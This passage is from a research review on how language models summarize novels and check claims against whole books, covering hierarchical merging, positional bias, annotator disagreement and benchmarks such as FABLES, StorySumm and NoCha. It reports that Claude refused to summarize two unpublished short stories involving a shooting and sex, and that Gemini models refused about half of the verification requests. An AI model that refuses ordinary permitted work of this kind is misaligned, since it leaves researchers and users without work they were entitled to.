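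If merging loses evidence, giving the model some of the original text during each merge should help. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tests this with Meta's Llama 3.1 on 194 books and 151 sets of court documents. Ou and Lapata checked the claims by hand for one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*. With plain merging, 59.1 per cent of the claims were correct, compared with 72.7 per cent when the model also received important sentences from the book. These percentages fit 13 and 16 correct claims out of 22, so the improvement may amount to three claims in one book.

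The gain was less clear over all 194 books. A score for agreement with a professionally written summary rose from 42.2 to 45.6. Of two scores for how well the book itself supported the summary, one rose slightly and the other fell slightly.

Passages from the book did not help when they replaced the chunk summaries instead of accompanying them. Only 48.8 per cent of the claims about Score's novel were then correct, and the final summaries tended to dwell on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. Without the chunk summaries, the model had text from the book but little to indicate which parts mattered to the story.

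### One running summary

The second method begins with a summary of the first chunk. The model then receives this summary with the next chunk and updates it, repeating this to the end of the book, which takes 59 updates for a book of 60 chunks. Chang and colleagues needed a separate prompt to shorten the summary whenever it exceeded a length limit, because the models kept adding material and rarely removed any.

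This method has an advantage for arcs because the model reads each chunk with a summary of the story so far. If the running summary still mentions the till when Hanna leaves town, the model can connect the two. But the key from chunk 6 has to stay in the summary through 54 updates, and each time the model shortens the summary, it may drop a detail that doesn't yet seem important.

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 100 recently published books by both methods. Four experienced proofreaders marked every passage that confused them and found 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Missing or poorly explained motives occurred 2.75 times per 100 sentences in the running summaries and 1.21 times in the merged ones. Contradictions were the only problem slightly more common with merging, at 1.03 per 100 sentences against 0.97. The proofreaders still found the running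 summary more detailed for 83 of the 100 books.

These figures measure coherence, not faithfulness, because the proofreaders did not have the books. They could notice if a summary gave no reason for Hanna's departure, but not if it gave a false one. Merging may therefore appear to leave out fewer motives partly because the model made some up. *BooookScore*, the automatic measure the team built from these annotations, has the same limitation. It is the share of sentences in a summary in which GPT-4 finds nothing confusing, and GPT-4 isn't given the book either.

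### The whole text in one pass

Even a model that receives the whole book has to compress it 200 to 1, and it may not use all parts equally. Researchers call this uneven use positional bias.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, needed an automatic judge to study how positional bias affects faithfulness. They compared candidates on eight collections of long-text summaries that people had already annotated. The best, GPT-4o with the full text, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries) of 64.1 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent. They chose MiniCheck, a smaller and cheaper model that reached 63.3 per cent.

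They then used MiniCheck to examine machine summaries from six collections of news articles, scientific papers and other texts. Each input consisted of several documents or sections. They gave each summary sentence the score from the document that supported it best. In four collections, faithfulness was U-shaped, with sentences about the first and last documents more faithful than those about the documents in between. In a fifth, where the prompt asked for a synthesis of all the documents, the trend was closer to a straight line. In the sixth, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were less faithful to the middle, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to it.

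The team also moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end and had GPT-4o summarize the rearranged text. The faithfulness scores for the five collections they tested were:

| Collection | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
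| MultiXScience (scientific papers) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents per input) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Placing the important documents in the middle produced the least faithful summaries in two collections and the most faithful in two others. Position mattered most in SummHay, which has the only novel-length inputs, averaging 88,000 words. GPT-4o was almost 22 points more faithful there with the important documents at the end than at the beginning. In a further experiment, the team added documents one at a time. On the scientific and medical papers, faithfulness first fell as the text grew and then rose again, which the team attributes to the models shifting their attention to the end of long inputs.

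This scoring method is poorly suited to whole-document claims. A sentence about a trend across five articles may not be fully supported by any one of them, and the method would then count it as unfaithful. The U-shape is therefore mainly evidence about local claims. Still, a model that neglects the middle of a novel could easily get an arc wrong. With only the early and late chapters of Hanna's story, it would produce a summary with a trusting sister and a sudden departure, much as the last merge did.

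Readers in the *FABLES* study noticed a similar problem with endings. Kim and colleagues report that at least 20 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries (about five of 24) over-emphasized the end of the book, as did 7.7 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's (two of 26). Chang and colleagues had seen the same tendency in Claude 2 with chunks of 88,000 tokens. Its summary of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, left out the first generation entirely, so someone relying on it could not judge how the family changed.

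GPT-4 Turbo's emphasis on endings may simply come from how books were divided into chunks. The model worked on chunks of 100,000 tokens, so a book of 121,000 tokens makes one full chunk and a second of about 21,000. If the model gives both chunk summaries equal space when it merges them, the last sixth of the book takes up half of the final summary.

### Chronology, and text outside the story

The *FABLES* readers' general comments also covered misplaced emphasis and chronological errors, and Kim and colleagues sorted the comments by type. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that drew each type of complaint, alongside the chunk size.

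| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Wrong chronology | Over-emphasis | Influence of text outside the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 36.0% | 34.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 46.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 50.0% | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 61.5% | 46.2% | 34.6% |

Errors of chronology matter for character arcs because a claim that somebody changed depends on the order of events. If a summary puts the fire before the counting of the till, Hanna's distrust looks like a result of the fire. Flashbacks can easily cause such errors, because a chunk from the middle of one may contain nothing that marks it as a flashback, and the model will then summarize it as the next event in the story. As expected, the two models with large chunks made the fewest such errors, but GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4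 by only about three summaries.

The last column concerns the pages before and after the story. The e-books included contents pages, dedications, acknowledgements and author biographies, and Kim and colleagues left these in the text. Sometimes the final chunk contained nothing else. One summary listed the people whom the author thanks. Another attributed the actions of a character called Charlie to Clair, although no character in the book is called Clair. A third claimed that the novel dealt with themes of the digital age. According to the reader, the story is not set in a modern world, but the author's social media accounts appear at the very end of the book.

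Merging summaries in pairs can give such material too much weight. The model receives two summaries of similar length and may have no way to tell that one covers half a novel and the other a page of acknowledgments. Claude's summaries showed no influence from these pages, but the pages led it to decline to merge its partial summaries of two books. Kim and colleagues prefer such a refusal to an invented story. Removing the extra pages before summarizing would be simpler, though a program would have to recognize them first.

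### Motives, themes and mistaken identities

Many false motives are ones a reader would expect from the genre. In one summary, a woman's abusive ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect because the murders were so meticulous, a normal deduction in a crime novel. A reader objected that he becomes a suspect because he abused her. In a summary of *Yellowface*, the narrator feels admiration when she meets her more successful rival at a literary event. According to a reader, nothing in the book shows that the narrator admires her rival.

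A plausible explanation is that language models have learned from many stories which motives usually go with which events, and they supply the usual motive when the real one has dropped out of the text in front of them. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues tested this. The model might equally have seen the right passage and misread it, and only the intermediate summaries could show which happened.

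When summarizing a famous book, a model may also draw on its memory of the book. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries written from a book's full text with summaries written from memory. To keep memory out of the full-text summaries, it withheld the title and author and told the model not to use anything it already knew. For the summaries from memory, it told the model to summarize the original book and not a film or television adaptation. Memory is a less likely source of error in *FABLES*, because the books were so new.

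Generic statements about themes probably have a different origin. Chang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo often wrote vague sentences, such as one about "the resilience and determination of the characters" in *A History of Burning*. Merging may encourage this, since a theme like resilience can apply to two summaries that have no events in common.

But small chunks can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 used the same chunk size as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, but readers called only 3.9 per cent of its summaries vague or generic, about a tenth of the share for either of the other two. Reading the whole text doesn't prevent vagueness either. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) had models assess entire books of up to 128,000 tokens in one pass. The models often produced generic critiques, even when they had to write a summary first, and their ratings correlated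 poorly with those of human readers.

Summarizers misidentify people partly because a chunk may refer to someone only as "Mother" or "he". The model then has to guess who this is, and a later merge may combine two different guesses. In its summary of *A History of Burning*, Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of the character Hari. GPT-4 got his parentage right in one place and wrong in another. In a novel about generations of one family, such a mistake could distort every later claim about inheritance.

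### Does reading the whole text help?

The *FABLES* results don't show whether models are more faithful with larger chunks, because Kim and colleagues did not vary the model and the chunk size separately. GPT-4 Turbo with chunks of 100,000 tokens was no more faithful than GPT-4 with chunks of 2,048. But GPT-4 Turbo might have done worse than GPT-4 if both had used the small chunks, in which case the large chunks helped.

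GPT-4 Turbo also seldom received a whole book at once. Kim and colleagues write that it and Claude often did, but by their own list of lengths, only five of the 26 books are shorter than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo needed at least one merge for the other 21. Claude's chunks of 180,000 tokens were large enough for every book except Rebecca Yarros's *Fourth Wing*. Claude was also the most faithful model, but that may be because it was the best model rather than because its chunks were larger.

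Chang and colleagues did vary the chunk size for a single model, Claude 2. When it merged summaries, 91.1 per cent of its sentences were free of coherence errors with chunks of 2,048 tokens and 90.3 per cent with chunks of 88,000. When it kept a running summary, the larger chunks raised the figure from 78.6 to 90.9 per cent, presumably because the model had far fewer updates to make. This is the cleaner experiment, but it measures only coherence.

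Tests from 2025 gave mixed results. Ou and Lapata compared merging with a single pass, using the larger of two Llama 3.1 models. In the novel they checked by hand, 60.0 per cent of the claims from the single pass were correct, against 59.1 per cent from merging. Over all the books, the merged summaries agreed better with the professional ones, scoring 42.2 against 35.2. But the comparison was unfair to the single pass, because Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000 tokens, the average book had 133,000, and the program cut off the excess. Many of the single-pass summaries were therefore based on books without their last pages. Scores for support in the book itself hardly differed, at 57.9 for the single pass and 57.8 for merging.

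Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's summaries were less faithful when it merged partial summaries or kept a running summary than when it was simply prompted with the full text. The running summaries tended to be faithful to either the first document or the last. But the inputs averaged between 800 and 7,600 words, which GPT-4o can read at once. The experiment therefore shows that merging does harm when it is unnecessary, and it is unclear whether the same holds for a novel.

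Researchers still use the older methods. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a test of book summaries that focus on a particular aspect, uses merged and running summaries by GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3.1 model. Newer models have made both methods unnecessary for most books. In *Attention Flows*, Kristensen-McLachlan gave models such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the full text of novels, the longest of which has 488,101 tokens. The study compared the resulting summaries with ones the models wrote from the title and author alone, not with merged ones.

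Nobody seems to have had readers check a current model's merged and single-pass summaries of the same recent books. In August 2026, *LongNovel* still called the relationship between text length and summary errors largely unexplored.

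## Disagreement among careful readers about motives, arcs and themes

Readers can disagree about a claim for three reasons. One of them may have missed or forgotten a passage. They may remember the same passages but infer different things from them. Or the claim may have two meanings, and each reader may judge a different one. We can't tell from an agreement figure, such as the 91.3 per cent in *FABLES*, which of these happened.

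In the story of Hanna and Piet, a summary might say Hanna leaves town because she no longer trusts her brother. A reader who has forgotten the till and the wrong time for the meeting may reject this, but will probably accept it once somebody points out the two scenes. Another reader may remember both scenes and still think Hanna leaves because the shop burned down. If the summary says Hanna abandons Piet, one reader may think this means she goes without him, and another that she leaves him in need.

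| Why readers disagree | What would end the disagreement | What the claim is |
|---|---|---|
| One of them missed a passage | Showing both of them the passage | Faithful or unfaithful, and one reader is mistaken |
| They infer different things from the same passages | Nothing in the source | An interpretation |
| The claim has two meanings | Rewording the claim | Ambiguous |

Some claims about a motive or an ending are matters of fact, not interpretation. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* takes its title from the film *Inception*, in which the hero spins a top that falls only if he is awake. In the last scene the top seems to wobble, and the film ends before it falls or steadies. A summary that says the top is about to fall is giving one reading of the scene, but a summary that says viewers see it fall is wrong.

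### Errors that readers missed until somebody pointed them out

Short texts make it easier to test how often careful readers miss errors, because the readers can reread the whole story. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 32 stories that amateurs had posted on two Reddit forums. Three GPT or Claude models summarized each story, producing 96 summaries. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139.

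Three people hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, judged every sentence and explained each rejection. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85. They found 35 of the 96 summaries unfaithful.

Subbiah and colleagues compared these labels with labels from two other protocols, although researchers usually treat labels with such high agreement as the truth. In the expert protocol, three of the researchers each judged every summary as a whole, then discussed their differences until they agreed. In the hybrid protocol, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three new Upwork workers read the list before giving their verdicts. The team then merged the results, accepting every error from the original and expert protocols and checking the hybrid ones by hand, which left 60 unfaithful summaries.

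| Protocol | Summaries rejected | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Found by this protocol alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork workers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 43 | 4 |
| Upwork workers with GPT-4's list | 65 | 50 | 6 |

The share of faithful summaries fell from 63.5 per cent under the first protocol to 37.5 per cent under the merged labels. The first two protocols have no false alarms in this comparison only because the team accepted all their rejections.

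In one story, a man says of his valentine that her heart was his, then kills her and eats her heart, as he does every year. Claude 2's summary says that he dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. The Upwork workers did not flag this error, although it is obvious once somebody mentions the ending. Agreement among models is no more reliable as a check. In another story, a narrator hears his dead mother berate him and answers that at least she can't hurt him any more, but all three summaries present the conversation as pleasant or comforting.

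Suggesting possible errors to people can persuade them of errors that aren't there. One summary called its heroine the victim of a curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was wrong because the curse was on her father, and the workers agreed. The researchers overruled them because the heroine says the curse condemned her to the life she leads. The workers who had GPT-4's list rejected 65 summaries, 15 of which were faithful according to the merged labels.

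The choice of annotators mattered at least as much as the protocol. In a preliminary comparison, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, accepted 97 per cent of the summaries, Upwork workers 64 per cent and the researchers 45 per cent. The team recommends combining several protocols and groups of annotators, and warns that relying on a single protocol or group will probably make summarizers look more faithful than they are.

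The 26-point drop in StorySumm is a reason to suspect that the *FABLES* figures are also too favourable, since a single reader labeled the claims for most of the books. The size of the effect in *FABLES* is unknown. StorySumm counts a whole summary as unfaithful if one sentence is, so its drop would be smaller if it had counted sentences instead. But a reader of a novel has far more to forget than a reader of a two-page story, and so may miss more errors.

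StorySumm can't show how often readers miss errors about themes, because the team told annotators to ignore commentary, such as a sentence about the enduring bonds of friendship. Many of the hard-to-find errors concerned small details, like a wrong pronoun. The three experts all agreed on only 46 per cent of the labels before their discussion, and on all of them afterwards. This suggests that most of their disagreements came from missed evidence, although discussion can also persuade people to give way, and the team had removed stories that were too ambiguous for its members to agree on.

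### Rewriting a claim that has two meanings

Much of the same team returned to these summaries in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*. In one story, strange figures appear to abduct a man, and the summary calls them aliens. Many annotators accept this as the obvious inference, while others object that it isn't explicit in the story. Both positions are reasonable. If the only labels are faithful and unfaithful, reporting the majority label from a two-to-one vote presents this difference of opinion as a fact about the summary.

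Two of the researchers sorted the disputed sentences into four types:

- Wording: a phrase overlaps in meaning with the story's own but can also mean something else.
- Detail: the summary assumes a small fact that the story does not state.
- Causation: the summary skips a step that explains why something happened.
- Explicit: the summary states as fact what the story only implies or deliberately leaves open.

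Wording was the most common type, and explicit the least common. Only the explicit type comes from ambiguity the story's author intended. Summarizers create the other three by accident, so better wording could often remove them.

The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric uses this idea to evaluate summaries:

1. Each sentence of the summary counts as one claim.
2. A language model receives the story, the summary and one sentence. Its instructions are to make the smallest edits that remove errors, vague wording and unsupported assumptions. If the sentence is clear and accurate, or is only commentary, the model repeats it unchanged.
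3. A program compares the two versions. If they are identical, the claim counts as unambiguous, and otherwise as ambiguous.
4. The number of changed words, and the number of reasons the model gives for the changes, indicate how serious the problem was.

To test whether rewriting helps, the team showed three Upwork annotators a summary with either the original sentence or a version rewritten by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three gave the same label to 36.4 per cent of the originals and 57.5 per cent of the rewrites. The difference is statistically significant, but the sample was small, as the percentages fit 16 of 44 originals and 27 of 47 rewrites.

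The baseline of 36 per cent is low because it covers only sentences that the model chose to rewrite. It is not much better than chance, since three people picking between two labels at random would all agree 25 per cent of the time. For model-written summaries in general, all three annotators agreed on 73 per cent of sentences, so rewriting closed a little more than half of the gap.

Part of the gain probably comes from correcting plain errors. Only 20 per cent of the original sentences were accepted by at least two annotators, compared with 89 per cent of the rewrites, so a majority judged most of the originals wrong. The metric does not separate errors from ambiguities. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its balanced accuracy was 69 per cent at identifying sentences that the researchers had marked as subjective and 68 per cent at identifying unfaithful ones. The number of sentences rewritten ranged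 from 203 to 486 out of 568, depending on the model and the instructions.

Rewriting a claim can also remove what made it interesting. "Hanna leaves town because she no longer trusts Piet" might become "Hanna leaves town without a word to Piet". Any reader could check the second version against one passage, but it no longer gives her motive. Annotators still preferred the rewritten claim in 77 per cent of cases.

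Summaries written by people can be ambiguous too. Three graduate students wrote 15 summaries of the same stories, and annotators agreed unanimously on 76 per cent of their sentences and 73 per cent of the models', a difference that is not significant. Genre seems to matter more than who wrote the summary. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, which deals mostly with short non-fiction, fewer than 1 per cent of 2,044 summary sentences were ambiguous. One said that a factory had moved because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the date may belong to the protests or to the move. In about another 9 per cent, the verdict depended on outside knowledge. For example, an article described a golfer putting on a green jacket, and a summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament, which only a reader who knows golf would recognise as the same thing.

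### Does the author's verdict settle the matter?

A story's author is the reader least likely to have missed a passage. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to judge summaries of their own short stories, 25 in total. The stories were unpublished, so the models could not have seen them in training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 were each told to summarize the stories and include some analysis. Claude refused two, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery.

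The writers rated each summary from one to four. GPT-4 received the top mark for faithfulness on 44 per cent of its summaries, Claude on 30 per cent and Llama on 8 per cent. The shares for analysis of the story's themes were 56, 43 and 20 per cent.

Seven of the writers also marked individual errors, finding 104 misrepresentations of the story and 104 pieces of analysis that the story did not support. Llama produced 70 of the unsupported pieces of analysis. Of the misrepresentations, 39 were about what a character did, 23 about what a character felt, 18 about who a character was, 15 about causes and 9 about the setting. Even summaries with the top mark for analysis contained more than one unsupported piece of analysis on average.

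Summaries by all three models received somewhat lower ratings for stories with unreliable narrators, though only ten stories had one. In one, a man who claims to want a small, normal life meets a woman who loves travelling, and he says that she is just like him. According to GPT-4's summary, the two share a desire for a simple life, but the only evidence that she wants one is his word, which the reader is not supposed to trust.

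When a writer rejects a claim about an event in their story, there is little reason to doubt the verdict. One summary said that a narrator decided to stay at a mountain summit. The writer had meant the line "The cold settled into me" to imply that the narrator died there, and a reader can check whether the line implies that.

A verdict on a feeling or a theme is less conclusive. One writer objected that "the ending of contentment is supposed to be contemplation". This shows what the writer intended, but a story can fail to convey its writer's intention. An intention that the text doesn't convey is outside information, like the place of *Wildfire* in its series. The rating scale mixed intention and text, since its top mark for analysis was for summaries that touched on what the writer had hoped to communicate.

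Authors can also overlook readings that their own text supports. One writer praised a summary because "it did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". The writer evidently judged the analysis by the story, since judging it by the author's intention would have meant calling it unsupported.

An author's rejection of a summary is therefore strong evidence when the author cites a passage to support it, and weaker when it rests on intention alone. The study can't show how often an author's intention differs from what readers find in the text, because no independent readers judged the same summaries. A few such readers for each story would have shown which of the authors' objections other people also found support for in the text.

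Claims about a story's emotional course are particularly hard for a single judge to assess, even if that judge is the author. For *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 81 adults at a Beijing university read literary excerpts in seven short parts and rate, after each part, how positive and intense their feeling was and how much sense of control it gave them. The typical reader's ratings correlated with the average of the other readers' ratings at 0.52 for positive feeling, 0.27 for intensity and 0.33 for control, where 1 is a perfect match. These were first impressions of passages of about 750 Chinese characters, and they concern what readers felt, not what the text depicts. But a claim that a novel grows steadily more oppressive is partly about what readers feel, so one reader's verdict on it could easily differ from another's.

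### Should interpretations count towards a faithfulness score?

One answer is to leave such claims out of the evaluation because nobody can judge them reliably. Both StorySumm and *Is the Top Still Spinning?* set aside commentary on themes. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, propose removing ambiguous summaries before scoring faithfulness. They call a summary ambiguous if it has several correct readings, given the document, that lead to opposite verdicts. Their example is a summary in which the German chancellor Angela Merkel speaks out after "US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is unfaithful if read as saying that Trump commented on Brexit, but faithful if Brexit is read as a separate item in the list. Koupaee and colleagues argue that an evaluator should not lose marks for choosing one valid reading.

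Evidence suggests that readers disagree more about interpretive claims. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, a model rewrote clear claims as subjective ones and subjective claims as clear ones. All three annotators agreed on 56 per cent of the claims meant to be clear but only 27 per cent of the subjective ones.

However, leaving out interpretations does not make the remaining labels reliable. The StorySumm annotators ignored all commentary and still missed 25 of 60 unfaithful summaries, and the ambiguous sentences were mostly about the plot. Readers can still judge many claims about a whole book. Kim and colleagues attributed only 7.2 per cent of the rejections in *FABLES* to subjective judgment, and readers of the NoCha novels were 97.4 per cent accurate on claims worded to have a definite answer.

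Excluding interpretations would also hide many errors. In *Reading Subtext*, the writers marked unsupported analysis as often as all other kinds of misrepresentation combined. If a score ignored analysis, a model could end every summary with a paragraph of invented themes and lose no points.

The evidence is weaker for the opposite view, that interpretation is what readers most want from a summary and a score that ignores it measures the wrong thing. One writer complained that a summary "completely misses the fundamental thread", and another found the events accurate but the subtext wrong or missing. In *Story Ribbons* (2025), a study of a tool that uses a language model to visualize storylines, eight participants said that the model failed to offer deeper literary insight. But five were uneasy about its more subjective ratings, such as how important something was, and one of the writers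 in *Reading Subtext* compared a summary with too many analyses to a high school English class. Some readers clearly want interpretation, but these comments do not show that they want it more than an accurate plot.

Language models are poor substitutes for people in judging interpretations. In *Reading Subtext*, Claude gave 85 per cent of the summaries the top mark for analysis, while the writers gave it to 39 per cent. GPT-4's marks for analysis correlated only weakly with the writers' (0.21), and Claude's hardly at all (0.02). *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in interpretations of interview excerpts. The model judge rewarded interpretations that matched the excerpt literally and followed the required format, whereas people looked for meaning and intent.

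Scoring interpretations separately would answer most of the objections on both sides. Several readers would judge each interpretive claim after seeing the same passages, and the score would record how many accepted it. With five readers, a theme that all of them reject can be treated as an error, while a three-to-two split means the summary should not have stated the claim as fact.

A summarizer could also present an interpretation as one possible reading, as in "Hanna's departure can be read as a break with Piet". Readers can test this claim by deciding whether the book supports the reading, without deciding whether it is the right one. But a long novel contains some support for almost any reading, so the claim is much easier to satisfy. Checkers would therefore also have to look for passages that count against the reading.

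## How well language models verify claims against an entire book

Readers who know a recent book are hard to find, and even they miss errors, so researchers have tried having a language model judge the claims. The model usually receives the text of the book and one claim, and answers true or false. A program sends the whole book again with each new claim.

Most of the detailed evidence on how well this works comes from two 2024 studies. Kim and colleagues tested models against the readers' labels in *FABLES*, and Karpinska and colleagues wrote new claims for their test. The two teams share several members.

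### Why accuracy misleads

Kim and colleagues tested models on 723 claims from seven of the *FABLES* books. Readers had labeled 654 of them faithful and 69 unfaithful. A program that accepted every claim would judge 90.5 per cent of them correctly but catch none of the unfaithful ones.

The F1 score avoids this problem. It is calculated separately for each label. For the unfaithful label, it is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of rejected claims that are unfaithful, and recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the model rejects. The harmonic mean is low unless both are fairly high. If a model rejects 80 of the 723 claims and 40 of those are unfaithful, its precision is 50 per cent, its recall is 58 per cent (40 of the 69 unfaithful claims) and its F1 is 0.54.

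A program that accepts every claim has an F1 of zero for the unfaithful label. One that rejects every claim has perfect recall but a precision of 9.5 per cent, which gives an F1 of 0.17. A useful checker has to score far higher than 0.17. F1 for the faithful label is much less informative, because accepting every claim already earns 0.95.

### Checking the *FABLES* claims automatically

The team chose books short enough to fit into one prompt, each with at least one unfaithful claim. It left out claims that readers had labeled partly supported or impossible to verify, because it considered those labels more subjective. This makes the test easier than checking a real summary, since partly supported claims were more common in *FABLES* than unfaithful ones.

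GPT-4 Turbo judged the claims under four conditions: given the claim alone, with the quotations the reader had supplied, with five passages from the book, or with the entire book. A search method called BM25 picked the five passages by the words they shared with the claim, giving more weight to rare words. Each passage had at most 256 tokens, so the five together made up one or two per cent of a typical book. Claude 3 Opus judged the claims only with the entire book.

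| Model | What it received | F1, unfaithful claims | Unfaithful claims caught (of 69) | Faithful claims wrongly rejected (of 654) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Claim alone | 0.167 | 55 | 534 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Reader's quotations | 0.259 | 57 | 315 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five retrieved passages | 0.249 | 41 | 219 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Entire book | 0.386 | 28 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Entire book | 0.582 | 41 | 31 |

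Kim and colleagues published the F1 scores. The counts in the last two columns follow from the scores for the two labels, assuming the models gave a verdict on every claim.

GPT-4 Turbo caught fewer unfaithful claims with the whole book than with any other kind of evidence, or with none. It rejected most claims, including most of the unfaithful ones, when it had little or no text, but accepted nearly all claims when it had the whole book. Its F1 score still rose, but only because a larger share of its rejections were correct (28 of 76, compared with 41 of 260 when it had the five passages).

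Claude 3 Opus was clearly better. It rejected 72 claims, 41 of them correctly, but accepted 28 of the 69 unfaithful claims. Its accuracy was 91.8 per cent, barely above the 90.5 per cent that accepting every claim would have achieved. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 87.7 per cent, below that baseline. Kim and colleagues concluded that even their best method was too unreliable to replace human readers.

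However, the readers also disagree with each other. Based on the double-checked books, each reader faults about two thirds of the claims that the other faults, so one reader measured against the other would have an F1 of about 0.67. The comparison is rough, because the readers were also judging partly supported claims, but it suggests that an F1 of 0.582 is closer to human performance than it looks.

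GPT-4 Turbo may also have judged its own summaries too leniently. When given the whole book, its F1 was 0.109 on unfaithful claims from its own summaries and 0.440 on those from Mixtral's. Claude scored 0.600 on the same GPT-4 Turbo claims, so at least some of them could be detected. But the 69 unfaithful claims were spread over five summarizers, so each score depends on a few verdicts, and Kim and colleagues warn against reading much into them.

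### Why the readers' quotations did so poorly

GPT-4 Turbo rejected almost half of the faithful claims when it had the quotations, even though these should have been the best evidence available, since people who had read the book picked them for each claim.

The main reason is that the quotations contain few names and little context, so they make sense only to somebody who knows the book. A model that has only a line of dialogue can't tell who is speaking or whether the speaker is lying. Because it has been told to accept only supported claims, it then rejects a claim that the quotation was meant to prove.

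GPT-4 Turbo wrongly rejected about a hundred fewer faithful claims with the passages found by BM25 than with human evidence, probably because the BM25 passages were longer and often contained names. Kim and colleagues write that human evidence did worse than retrieval, which is true for faithful claims, with F1 scores of 0.675 and 0.779. For unfaithful claims, human evidence did slightly better, with 0.259 against 0.249, but the difference is too small to matter.

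When Kim and colleagues lengthened the BM25 passages, the scores improved, but on unfaithful claims they stayed below those for the whole book. The team suggests that even long passages may lack the context needed to check broader claims.

### Which unfaithful claims got through

Kim and colleagues took the unfaithful claims that the models had accepted and classified them by the reasoning needed to reject them. About 75 per cent required combining several pieces of evidence from the book (multi-hop reasoning), compared with 62.8 per cent for the seven books overall.

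The gap implies a larger difference in how often the models failed on the two kinds of claim. Given the whole book, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo together judged unfaithful claims 138 times and failed to reject them half the time. If the 75 per cent refers to these failures, the models accepted about 60 per cent of the multi-hop claims and about a third of the others. The pieces of evidence for a multi-hop claim may lie close together, so this is only indirect evidence about evidence scope.

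The team also found that 23.1 per cent of Claude's errors, the largest group, concerned information outside the story itself. Another 20.5 per cent involved common-sense reasoning, and in 12.8 per cent Claude confused characters. Models often confuse characters when they have lost track of a whole book, since many novels introduce a person under one name and reveal much later that it's somebody else.

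### Pairs of claims that differ in one detail

*FABLES* has few unfaithful claims, and some of them are obviously wrong. Karpinska and colleagues designed NoCha to avoid both problems. Its 1,001 claim pairs cover 67 novels, of which 63 came out in 2023 or 2024 and four are classics.

Eighteen freelancers and five volunteers, three of them members of the research team, wrote the claims, and only about books they had read. For each pair, a writer made a true statement about an event or character, wrote a false version about the same thing, and explained why it was false. New writers practised by correcting false claims that a model had generated, and about 30 per cent of the pairs include a model-generated claim. Two of the researchers then checked every pair and settled unclear or subjective cases with the writers.

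Every true claim is paired with a false one. The model judges each claim separately, with the whole book as input, and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Random guessing gives a pair accuracy of 25 per cent, and a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

This scoring exposes verdicts that happen to be right and would otherwise pass for careful reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the true claim that the narrator of Stevenson's train mystery hints early at how the first victim dies, and it correctly quoted the hint from chapter 2. But it also accepted the false claim that no hint appears before chapter 11, saying that the book gave no clear hints until then.

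The 97.4 per cent figure for human readers comes from new readers of six of the books, who gave the expected label to 148 of 152 claims.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 83.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% |
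| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% | 78.1% | 34.2% |

The human figure is for single claims, so it isn't comparable with the last column. GPT-4o judged 76.7 per cent of single claims correctly, about 21 points below the readers. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

The models didn't all judge the same books. The longest ones are too long for GPT-4o, and the two Gemini models refused about 48 per cent of the requests, probably because of copyright. The ranking is the same on the 354 pairs that all six models judged.

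Unlike most of these models, which rejected too many claims, Claude 3 Opus accepted too many. It caught 65 per cent of the false claims in NoCha and, by the counts above, 59 per cent of the unfaithful ones in *FABLES*. It wrongly rejected 18 per cent of the true claims in NoCha but only 5 per cent of the faithful ones in *FABLES*. True statements in a summary are often plain facts about the plot, whereas the NoCha writers tried to write claims that need close reading.

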